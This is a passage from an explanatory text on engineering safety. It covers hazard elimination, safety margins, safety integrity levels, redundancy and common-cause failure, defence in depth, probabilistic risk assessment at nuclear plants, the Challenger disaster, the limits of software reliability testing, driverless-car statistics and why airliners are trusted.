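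Elimination has limits. Petrol is useful because it burns, so no refinery can eliminate that hazard. Kletz thought good design and operation could keep large stocks under control, and he did not want to ban them. He complained, though, that designers had usually accepted whatever quantity the process required without thinking about it. Changing the chemical process is much easier in the laboratory than after the company has built the plant. Eliminating a hazard in one place can also move it elsewhere. If a works replaces its chlorine tank with small daily deliveries, more lorries will carry chlorine through the town.

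### Substituting something safer

Substitution keeps the activity but changes the material or the process. Chemists used to make acid chlorides with dimethylformamide as a catalyst, until they found that the catalyst reacted to form a potent carcinogen. Murphy and Ackroyd report that using triethylamine instead avoided the problem.

Substitution needs more knowledge than elimination because the substitute has hazards of its own. A solvent that boils at a lower temperature can help stop a reaction from overheating, but it gives off more vapour and catches fire more easily. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) doubts that any technology will ever be inherently safer in every respect. The CDC advises employers to compare the new risks with the old ones, including how the substitute combines with other substances in the workplace, but a new chemical can seem safer in this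 comparison simply because it has a short track record.

### Safety margins

A bridge designer who expects a maximum load of 100 tonnes may build the bridge to carry 200. The ratio, here 2, is called a *safety factor*. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five sources of failure that safety factors cover: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe variations in loads and materials with statistics. The other three are mistakes or gaps in the engineer's understanding. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could adjust for the possibility that it is itself wrong, but a safety factor gives some protection even in that case.

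But a safety factor does not measure how likely a failure is. The structure in the earlier strength-and-load example had a safety factor of 2.5 and a failure probability of about 1 in 370. If more consistent steel halved the standard deviation of the structure's strength, the safety factor would still be 2.5, but the failure probability would be about 1 in 700,000. Even this figure depends on the assumption that strength follows a normal distribution. Hansson points out that test data often cannot distinguish between two distributions that are similar for typical samples but differ widely for the weakest ones.

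A margin also protects only against more of the stress it was designed for. Thicker steel resists higher pressure, but it does not stop an operator from opening the wrong valve. A margin can even make an accident worse. In 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories in Florida, killing four people. The reactor normally ran at about 3.5 bar, had a safety disc that would burst at about 28 bar, and could withstand about 41 bar. When the intended reaction ran out of control, it set off a second one, which later tests showed could raise the pressure by 2,200 bar per minute. At that rate the pressure would rise from the disc's limit to the vessel's limit in less than half a second. Murphy and Ackroyd conclude that a vessel that had vented, or even burst, at a lower pressure would have released less energy.

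### Barriers and automatic protection

A barrier separates a hazard from whatever it could harm. *Passive* barriers, such as blast walls, work without anything switching on. *Active* protection, such as a sprinkler or an automatic valve, has to detect a problem and respond to it. AIChE considers inherent and passive measures the most reliable, but expects a plant to need active protection and good procedures too.

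The designer of a barrier has to know what it must stop. In 2008 a runaway reaction burst a vessel at an insecticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and two people died. A tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, stood near the vessel. The plant had identified a nearby explosion and fire as a danger to the tank in its risk assessment, so it had installed water cannons to keep the tank cool and a shield against debris. Murphy and Ackroyd credit these measures with preventing a much worse accident. The measures worked because someone had anticipated roughly the right accident, which would not have been necessary if the plant had stored no methyl isocyanate.

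Active protection can break down, so engineers try to design it to *fail safe*. On a train with a dead man's handle, for example, the brakes come on if the driver falls asleep and lets go. This works only if the system has a safe state that it can reach quickly, and an airliner in mid-air, unlike a train, cannot stop.

### Safety integrity levels

Suppose the chlorine tank has an automatic system that stops the flow when the tank is nearly full. The international standard IEC 61508 specifies how reliable such a protective function must be by assigning it a *safety integrity level*, or SIL. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the levels are:

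| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

To choose a level, the analyst compares the risk without the protective function to the risk the operator can tolerate. If the tank would otherwise overfill and release chlorine once in 20 years, and the operator wants this to happen no more than once in 10,000 years, the function must reduce the frequency by a factor of 500, which requires SIL 2. For functions that act more often or run continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. The strictest end of SIL 4 is one dangerous failure per billion hours, the same figure aviation regulators use for a catastrophic failure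 condition.

The analyst can also count other protection. If an alarm prompts the operator to stop the pump nine times out of ten, the automatic system needs to reduce the risk by only a factor of 50, and SIL 1 is enough. But if the alarm and the automatic system use the same level gauge, a stuck gauge disables both, and the alarm doesn't provide the protection the analyst counted.

A SIL applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the valve, so good parts alone do not guarantee that the function meets it. The standard also requires evidence of careful design, because hardware failure rates do not account for mistakes in the specification or the software. Much of this evidence is about how engineers developed the system. A disciplined process is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it does not show how often the finished software will fail. If nobody has listed a hazard, the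 system will have no protective function for it.

### Redundancy and common causes

Engineers often install a second pump, sensor or valve in case the first fails. Suppose a tank has two shut-off channels, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a technician who sets both sensors wrongly:

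- Chance of a shared failure: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- Chance that both fail separately: 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081
- Total: about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The pair is still ten times less likely to fail than a single channel, but a hundred times more likely to fail than the first calculation implied. Adding a third identical channel would hardly help. With independent failures, it would reduce the chance of failure to one in a billion, but if the shared cause disables all three channels, the chance remains about 1 in 10,000. An engineer would do much better to spend the money on removing the shared cause.

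Analysts call the shared fraction the *beta factor*. According to *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* by exida, a company that sells software for these calculations, IEC 61508 gives values of 1% to 10% for field equipment and 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics. Even at 0.5%, the two channels would fail together about once in 167,000 demands, six times as often as independent channels.

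The beta factor can therefore matter more than any other number in the calculation, yet under the standard the analyst usually estimates it by scoring answers to a checklist about design and operation. Failure records are a better basis for the estimate where they exist. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses 15 years of failure reports to estimate shared failures in US nuclear plants. Software has no comparable record, and copying a program does not protect against an error in it, because every copy will fail in the same way on the same input. AI developers who layer safeguards face a similar problem if the safeguards share a weakness.

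### Containment and emergency response

Containment limits harm after prevention has failed. A strong building around a reactor holds in radioactive material, and a low wall around a storage tank stops a spill from spreading. Containment is an exception to the general pattern because it acts late in an accident but requires little knowledge of the cause. The designer mainly needs to know how much material, heat and pressure the structure must withstand, though those estimates can also be wrong.

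Emergency response can deal with an even wider range of causes, since a town can use the same evacuation plan after a burst tank or a lorry crash. It needs time, a warning that people receive and understand, and staff who have practised. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that reactor accidents usually leave a substantial period between the first fault and the point at which nobody can prevent damage to the core. At Flixborough, by contrast, nobody in the control room escaped.

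Hansson favors protection of this kind even when the calculated risk is very low, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. He imagines a ship that engineers calculate is almost unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved. He would keep the lifeboats, although an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject them. The Titanic carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board because people trusted its watertight compartments.

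Hansson's argument is convincing for lifeboats, which are simple and work whatever sinks the ship. But any calculation may be wrong, so the same argument could justify almost any additional protection, and it provides no stopping point. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards addressed this problem in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999). If a reactor's core were damaged only once in 10,000 years, a containment that failed half the time would generally be enough to meet the US safety goal for prompt deaths. The committee did not consider this sufficient, and proposed that regulators also limit how uncertain the estimate could be. If the uncertainty was too great, they would require a better containment or a lower estimated risk.

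### Defence in depth

*Defence in depth* combines these methods in several protective layers, so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. NRC (2016), the US nuclear regulator, traces the idea in its field to a 1957 report, which said that even if an accident destroyed a reactor's core, two more lines of defence would have to fail before the public was in danger. The IAEA report describes five levels:

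1. Conservative design and high-quality construction prevent faults.
2. Control and monitoring systems detect faults and correct them.
3. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, control the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Staff use additional measures to limit a severe accident.
5. Emergency services protect people outside the plant if radioactive material escapes.

The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses these five levels. The arrangement relies on the levels being independent. A fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it, so the 1996 report calls for physical separation between duplicate safety systems. At Fukushima, in Japan, a tsunami in 2011 flooded emergency generators meant to power the reactors' cooling systems after a loss of outside power. For some events, such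 as the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, independent levels may not be feasible. Engineers then rely on better materials, larger margins and regular inspection.

The psychologist James Reason pictured these layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from mistakes made on the day of the accident, and others come from earlier decisions about design, maintenance or management and can go unnoticed for years. At Flixborough, for example, a proper design review, a pressure test or a safer location for the control room could each have saved lives, and all three were missing before the day of the explosion.

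Holes can line up because of a shared cause, although the picture can suggest that they do so only by bad luck. A company in a hurry, for example, may skip both the design review and the pressure test. Adding another slice that the same managers control may not help much against this kind of common-cause failure.

Experts also disagree about what the layers are for. A paper by some of the Advisory Committee's members, included in the committee's letter, contrasts two views. On the *structuralist* view, designers should keep asking what happens if a protection fails, and regulators should insist on containment and emergency plans whatever the estimated probability of an accident. On the *rationalist* view, layers compensate for gaps in the risk analysis, so a better analysis may justify fewer of them. The committee complained that appeals to defence in depth had at times been arbitrary and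 had delayed sensible changes to regulations. But it noted that fire risk assessments ignored damage from smoke, and was prepared to demand smoke barriers without waiting for a calculation.

Each approach corrects a weakness in the other. Probabilistic analysis revealed important accident sequences that reactor designers missed when they considered systems separately. Structural requirements protect against some accidents that the analysts have missed. As a compromise, the paper suggested using the structuralist approach for the main lines of defence and the rationalist approach for the details within them. This seems sensible, since an error about containment could harm thousands of people, while many errors at lower levels leave other protections in place.

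### When protection creates danger

Extra safeguards can also cause accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear weapons safety, argued that a redundant part can interfere with the system it is supposed to protect. He also warned that people may take less care when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes, and that managers may use the added safety as a reason to run the system harder. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents, also saw safety devices as a source of complexity.

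Some evidence supports Sagan's point about behaviour. Hansson cites research showing that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. People can therefore use up some of the benefit of a safety device, but this doesn't show that better brakes made driving more dangerous overall. In the example of the two shut-off channels, the second channel reduced failures tenfold even with a common cause. Carelessness would have to make dangerous overfilling ten times as frequent to cancel that gain. This is possible in a badly run plant, but it is a strong assumption to make in general.

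Engineers can avoid many of the technical problems by keeping layers simple, diverse and physically separate. A wall around a tank has no software that could send a false signal to the pumps. Two valves that work on different principles are less likely to share a defect, and a fire in one room is less likely to disable equipment in another. With diverse equipment, however, staff have to learn to maintain two kinds, and both may still be built to the same mistaken specification.

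These precautions do less to prevent complacency, partly because layers can hide each other's failures. A backup valve can seize without anyone noticing until it is needed. Suppose that such a valve fails once in 50 years on average, and that staff test it annually and repair any fault. Each failure will last six months on average, so the valve will be out of action about 1% of the time. If managers decide that the other layers make annual tests unnecessary and test it every five years, that figure rises to about 5%. The IAEA report rejects this kind of reasoning and says that having several levels of defence does not justify operating without one of them.

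Regular tests can find a seized valve, but not a hazard that nobody designed a test for. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) accepts that some hazards will inevitably come to light only during operation, through warning signs or accidents. If one layer of protection fails and the next one holds, the staff have a chance to learn about the hazard before it kills anyone, provided they investigate the failure instead of just concluding that the system worked.

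## What calculations and test records can show about rare accidents

A regulator judging whether a set of protective layers is enough needs to know how often all of them will fail together. In a well-designed plant this may happen once in many thousands of years, so engineers can't measure the frequency by counting failures. They can calculate it from the failure rates of the parts, or run the system for as long as is practical and draw conclusions from the results. They can learn a good deal about rare accidents from both methods, but usually neither can confirm that a system meets a limit as strict as aviation's one in a billion per flight hour.

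### A small model of the chlorine tank

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates accident frequencies by combining the failure rates of parts in a logical model of the system. The model uses two kinds of diagram, *event trees*, which trace what could follow from an initial event, and *fault trees*, which trace a failure back to its possible causes.

Suppose that once in ten years the pump keeps running after the chlorine tank is full. (All the figures here are invented.) An automatic shut-off should close the inlet valve. If it fails, chlorine escapes through a vent into a scrubber, a device that absorbs the gas. If the scrubber fails too, the gas drifts with the wind, which blows towards the houses a quarter of the time.

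A fault tree gives the chance that the shut-off fails. The system has one valve and two level gauges, either of which can trigger it, so it fails if the valve jams or if both gauges fail:

- Both gauges fail: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004
- The valve jams: 0.002
- The shut-off fails: 0.0004 + 0.002 = 0.0024

If the scrubber fails one time in 20, the event tree has four outcomes:

| What happens after the tank is full | Calculation | Frequency per year |
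|---|---|---|
| The shut-off works | 0.1 × 0.9976 | About 1 in 10 |
| The shut-off fails, the scrubber works | 0.1 × 0.0024 × 0.95 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Both fail, the wind blows away from the houses | 0.1 × 0.0024 × 0.05 × 0.75 | 9 in a million |
| Both fail, the wind blows towards the houses | 0.1 × 0.0024 × 0.05 × 0.25 | 3 in a million |

Even someone who distrusts the model's final result can use it to compare improvements. The single valve accounts for five-sixths of the shut-off failures, so adding a second valve would cut these failures to about a sixth of their current rate, while adding a third gauge would cut them by only 16%.

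Now suppose that the shut-off and the scrubber share an electricity supply that the diagrams don't show, and that it fails 1 in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. These failures add another 25 in a million per year to the last line (0.1 × 0.001 × 0.25), so gas reaches the houses about nine times as often as the analyst calculated. The advice was also wrong, because a second valve on the same supply would fail along with the first.

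A real plant has far more paths than this. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, estimated that a reactor has perhaps billions, so analysts have to select those that seem to matter. Many parts can also fail partially, as when a valve leaks, and fires vary in size and may burn for a minute or a day.

Failure rates are also hard to estimate, especially for human error. *Complexity for complexity* (Ale and Slater, 2023) describes a "denominator problem". To estimate how often an error leads to an accident, an analyst needs to know how many times it could have, but companies mostly record failures per year. A railway, for example, knows how many trains ran past a red signal but may not know how many stopped at one.

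### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, or WASH-1400, was the first full assessment of this kind for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the agency's historian, says that by 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees that could be applied to reactors. MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and the Commission's Saul Levine spent three years and $3 million on the project.

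Some people at the Commission doubted that the method was ready. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, and one official, Hanauer, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared reactor accidents with other disasters and presented the low probabilities with much more confidence than the data justified.

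After fierce criticism of the calculations, the NRC, which had taken over regulation, set up an outside review in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. His group called the study a conscientious and honest effort and considered the basic method sound, but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Weak treatment of common-cause failures would make them too low, while the study also made little allowance for operators who improvise during an accident, as staff had done in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which would make them too high. The group was sure only that the margins of error were much too narrow. Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk.

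The nuclear industry's consultants were less cautious. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bars were 13 times too small. Even a defender of reactor safety thus agreed with Lewis that the study understated the uncertainty. The NRC disavowed the executive summary and, according to the campaign group WISE International, said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable.

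Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a small loss of coolant that the operators misunderstood. WASH-1400 had named small coolant losses and operator error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect these findings. Official inquiries after the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing it as important for licensing, new designs and inspections.

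The accident vindicated part of the study, but it did not test the estimated frequency of core melts, because a single melt is compatible with a wide range of frequencies. Thomas Pigford, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, wrote in *Supplemental View by Thomas H Pigford* that earlier studies, including WASH-1400, had suggested far more core damage and larger releases from the fuel than actually occurred.

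### Counting meltdowns after Fukushima

By March 2011 the world's commercial power reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of core melts was 0.7. The actual number depends on which core melts are counted, but one core had melted at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima.

| What counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 |
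|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted core | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.1% |
| Every accident | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 4% |
| Every accident except Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,250 | 16% |

Critics of nuclear power count each damaged core separately, and some include earlier reactors in which part of the fuel melted, such as Fermi in 1966, which brings the total to around ten. Defenders leave out Chernobyl because WASH-1400 studied two American plants and not the Soviet design. They add that operators have improved their plants since 1979, so an average over the whole period overstates today's risk.

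Counting every core treats the three at Fukushima as separate evidence, although one tsunami disabled all of them. Leaving out Chernobyl is fair when testing WASH-1400's prediction, but it understates how often reactors melt. Counting accidents is the best general measure, and it gives a rate about four times the prediction. With only three accidents, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 1,700 reactor-years to 1 in 23,000, which just includes the predicted rate. Several thousand reactor-years have since passed without another core melt, bringing the average down to about 1 in 7,000 reactor-years. None of these counts can confirm the much lower frequencies that designers claim for new reactors.

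The cause of the Fukushima accident is stronger evidence against the calculations than the number of accidents is. WASH-1400 had concluded that earthquakes and fires added negligibly to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues were "unconvinced" in 1978, and Fukushima supported their doubts. The earthquake and tsunami disabled both outside and backup power, much as the loss of the shared electricity supply disabled both the shut-off and the scrubber at the chlorine works.

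### Ranking weaknesses

Most defenders of probabilistic assessment now put less weight on the estimate of total risk than on the ranking of the failures that contribute to it. Even if the total is poorly estimated, the ranking can show where to spend money. The Reactor Safety Study found that the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. Operators had dealt with the valve in the affected reactors by the time of the Lewis review.

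A ranking of causes can stay the same despite large errors if the errors affect every estimate alike. If every part of the chlorine tank's shut-off were three times as likely to fail, the valve would still cause most of the failures. But its share would fall from 83% to 63%, because tripling the failure rate of each gauge makes a double failure nine times as likely. A bigger error could therefore reverse the order. A single omission can also reverse it, as leaving out the shared electricity supply did.

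Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method widely to trace accident sequences, even where data were poor, as long as analysts stated what they did not know. They advised against using it to calculate absolute probabilities for parts of a plant that lacked adequate data. This was sensible advice, and the NRC came to use the method this way once it no longer had to prove that reactors were safe. But although operators can use a ranking of accident sequences to decide what to fix first, regulators cannot determine from it whether a plant is safe enough to run, which the limits on individual and societal risk were supposed to settle.

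### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

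NASA already had evidence against the lower figure. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. After allowing for early design errors and special care, Feynman thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible. The Shuttle used two such rockets on each flight. NASA officials replied that these figures were for unmanned rockets, and that the chance of success on a manned mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0."

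Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines were just as far apart. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers said 1 in 300, its management said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, this came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that nobody had solved.

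Challenger was lost on the Shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, NASA had a 79% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, success was almost certain. So the 24 safe flights only slightly favoured the managers' estimate. The loss was much stronger evidence for the engineers' estimate, which gave a 22% chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 25 flights, compared with 1 in 4,000 on the managers' estimate. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, a loss rate of about 1 in 68.

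Before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings in the shuttle's rocket joints on earlier flights. NASA officials counted those flights as successes because the crews returned safely. On one flight, the gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius, which officials described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning that nobody understood the joint.

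### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out how bad the system could be and still produce such a run, set this chance equal to 5%:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

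According to the *rule of three* in statistics, an engineer who sees 300 trials without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. This confidence level means that a system with a higher failure rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

When the Lewis group wrote its report, the largest commercial reactors had accumulated about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record alone could show only that the risk was below 1 in 100 per reactor-year. WASH-1400's estimate was 200 times lower, and only its model supported the difference. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, wrote in a footnote to the report that he doubted the method could establish with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

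The rule requires three billion hours without a catastrophic failure for aviation's limit of one such failure per billion hours. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years. A world fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would take 60 years, and all its aircraft would need the same version of the system. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to 4.7 billion hours.

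The limit is not absurdly strict. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with a system that just met the limit, would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so a much weaker limit would be hard to accept. But engineers can need a level of safety that they cannot show they have reached.

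### Software

Engineers can test a pump for wear by running it hard, or build it thicker than necessary. Software fails when a particular combination of inputs triggers a design mistake, not because it wears out. There may be no identifiable stress that a tester could increase to make the mistake appear sooner.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system against a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in 10 billion hours. If the system just met this target, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years.

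They then considered whether engineers could avoid the wait by tracking how a program improves as they remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% after the removal of six bugs. Flight software that handles ten inputs per second would need a chance of failure of about 3 in a million billion per input. If the program followed the same trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

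Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns from testing in a real project, a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the program's estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to start by finding the bugs that cause frequent failures. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

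According to the same paper, someone who knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program would therefore have only a 1 in 11 chance of surviving the next 10,000. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the program can be more optimistic. But anyone who concludes after 1,000 hours that it will probably last a million must essentially have believed that before the test began.

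One possible reason for such trust is that the company has used the same methods successfully before. If its last ten programs all met the target, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. The 1 in 12 chance of missing it is still far greater than one in a billion. Combining this record with a long test would not change the conclusion much.

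Engineers have also tried having separate teams write different versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100, according to Butler and Finelli. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Voting probably still helps, but nobody can measure how much at the reliability levels required.

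Butler and Finelli's test can still be practical for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input per day and a computer can check each in a tenth of a second, the test takes only 1.3 years. Flight controls work much too fast for testing to be sped up this way. The international standard for safety integrity levels highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with such tests.

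Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that tests cannot give a low enough bound for avionics, but argues that a safe system may not need one. Other protections can prevent a software failure from causing an accident, and engineers correct bugs after they appear. Suppose a program has ten dangerous bugs, each causes one failure in service before engineers fix it, and one failure in ten leads to an accident. The expected total is one accident over the program's life, however many aircraft use it. This calculation is more realistic than one that assumes engineers never fix bugs, but it depends on reporting every failure, correcting all copies quickly and not introducing new bugs. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad correction can make a program much less reliable.

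### Driverless cars

Driverless cars do not have to meet aviation's limit, but showing that they are as safe as human drivers would still take years of test driving. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in America. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the reasoning behind the rule of three to this figure. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

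The paper assumed a small test fleet, and companies have since put far more cars on the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, up from 96 million in June. At that pace, it would have reached about 250 million by autumn 2026. Since the fleet has kept growing, the total has probably passed Kalra and Paddock's figure.

But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody has died. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the rate for human drivers includes deaths in which one of the vehicles did nothing wrong. Counting this death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. An analyst who excludes it should also remove similar deaths from the human rate, which would make that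 rate lower and harder to beat.

Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common. Waymo reports roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. This is the company's own analysis, and human drivers do not report every crash, but ordinary errors in the comparison could not easily explain such a large difference. The result is good evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries on the city streets where they have mostly driven. It is weaker evidence about deaths, and weaker still about motorways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in November 2025.

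Cars with a low crash rate can still have a dangerous fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which American law forbids because children may be crossing. No child was hurt, so the problem did not show up in the injury figures, and no component had broken. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) explains that many hazards in automated driving come from situations the system handles badly while every part works as designed. The relevant safety standard calls for developers to keep looking for these situations but gives no numerical test for when few enough remain undiscovered.

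Each software update complicates the record further. Companies all keep counting the miles driven before an update, and it would be unreasonable to ignore 100 million miles because of a small correction. On a strict view, though, the updated software is a new system with no miles of its own. A company that counts the earlier miles is assuming that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which those miles do not show.

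### Why people trust airliners

Airliners are extremely safe, although no test or calculation could have shown this before they entered service. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that engineers know airliners are reliable mainly because airliners have flown for so long. The world fleet flies tens of millions of hours a year, investigators study the accidents in great detail, and manufacturers fix the problems that investigators find. The lessons remain valid because manufacturers change their designs slowly. A new airliner has much the same shape, engines and control systems as the last one, so decades of experience with old aircraft are also evidence about the new one.

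Engineers gained this knowledge from accidents that killed many people. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in flight in 1954 because of metal fatigue that its designers had not predicted. Concorde did not fly enough for its record to be a reliable measure of its safety. It flew for 24 years without a fatal accident, but there were so few Concordes that the type had completed fewer than 100,000 flights when one crashed near Paris in 2000. That single accident gave it one of the worst fatal accident rates of any airliner. Downer argues that reactors are in a similar position, because there are only a few hundred of them, of many designs, and the public will not tolerate learning from a long series of meltdowns.

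Littlewood and Strigini describe the same source of confidence in conventional engineering. If designers change only a few parts, and tests show that the new parts are better than the old ones, they have good reason to expect the whole machine to be at least as safe as before. This reasoning is much weaker for software, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Changing a few lines can affect a seemingly unrelated function.

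One objection to Downer is that aviation has made large changes safely. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, put computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, and the Boeing 787 of 2011 has a body made largely of composites instead of aluminium. Downer can reply that neither technology was new. Military aircraft and Concorde had used electronic controls, and manufacturers had used composites in less critical parts for years. The reply is fair, but it makes Downer's theory harder to test, because almost any successful innovation has some precedent.

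The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a long service record can encourage false confidence when engineers misjudge which changes are small. It was the latest version of an aircraft from the 1960s, and Boeing had worked hard to keep it similar to its predecessor. But its new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings led to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The case also supports Downer's view that certification cannot guarantee safety.

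The effect of slow design change is also hard to isolate, because aviation gained better weather radar, flight simulators, collision warnings and pilot training over the same decades. Fault trees and component tests helped engineers find weaknesses and choose the corrections that made later aircraft safer. This is compatible with Downer's claim that these methods cannot prove a failure rate of one in a billion, which the arithmetic supports. His account of where the reliability came from is plausible but less certain, since there is no comparable history in which designs changed faster and the other improvements stayed the same.

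## Why complex systems defeat prediction

Engineers can judge a new airliner partly by the record of earlier ones, but when a system is largely new, they have to predict its behaviour from what they know about its parts. They can make such predictions for a bridge or a jet engine, but not for some systems with far fewer parts. People usually explain this by calling such systems complex, but they also use that word for anything large, random or confusing.

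### What complexity is

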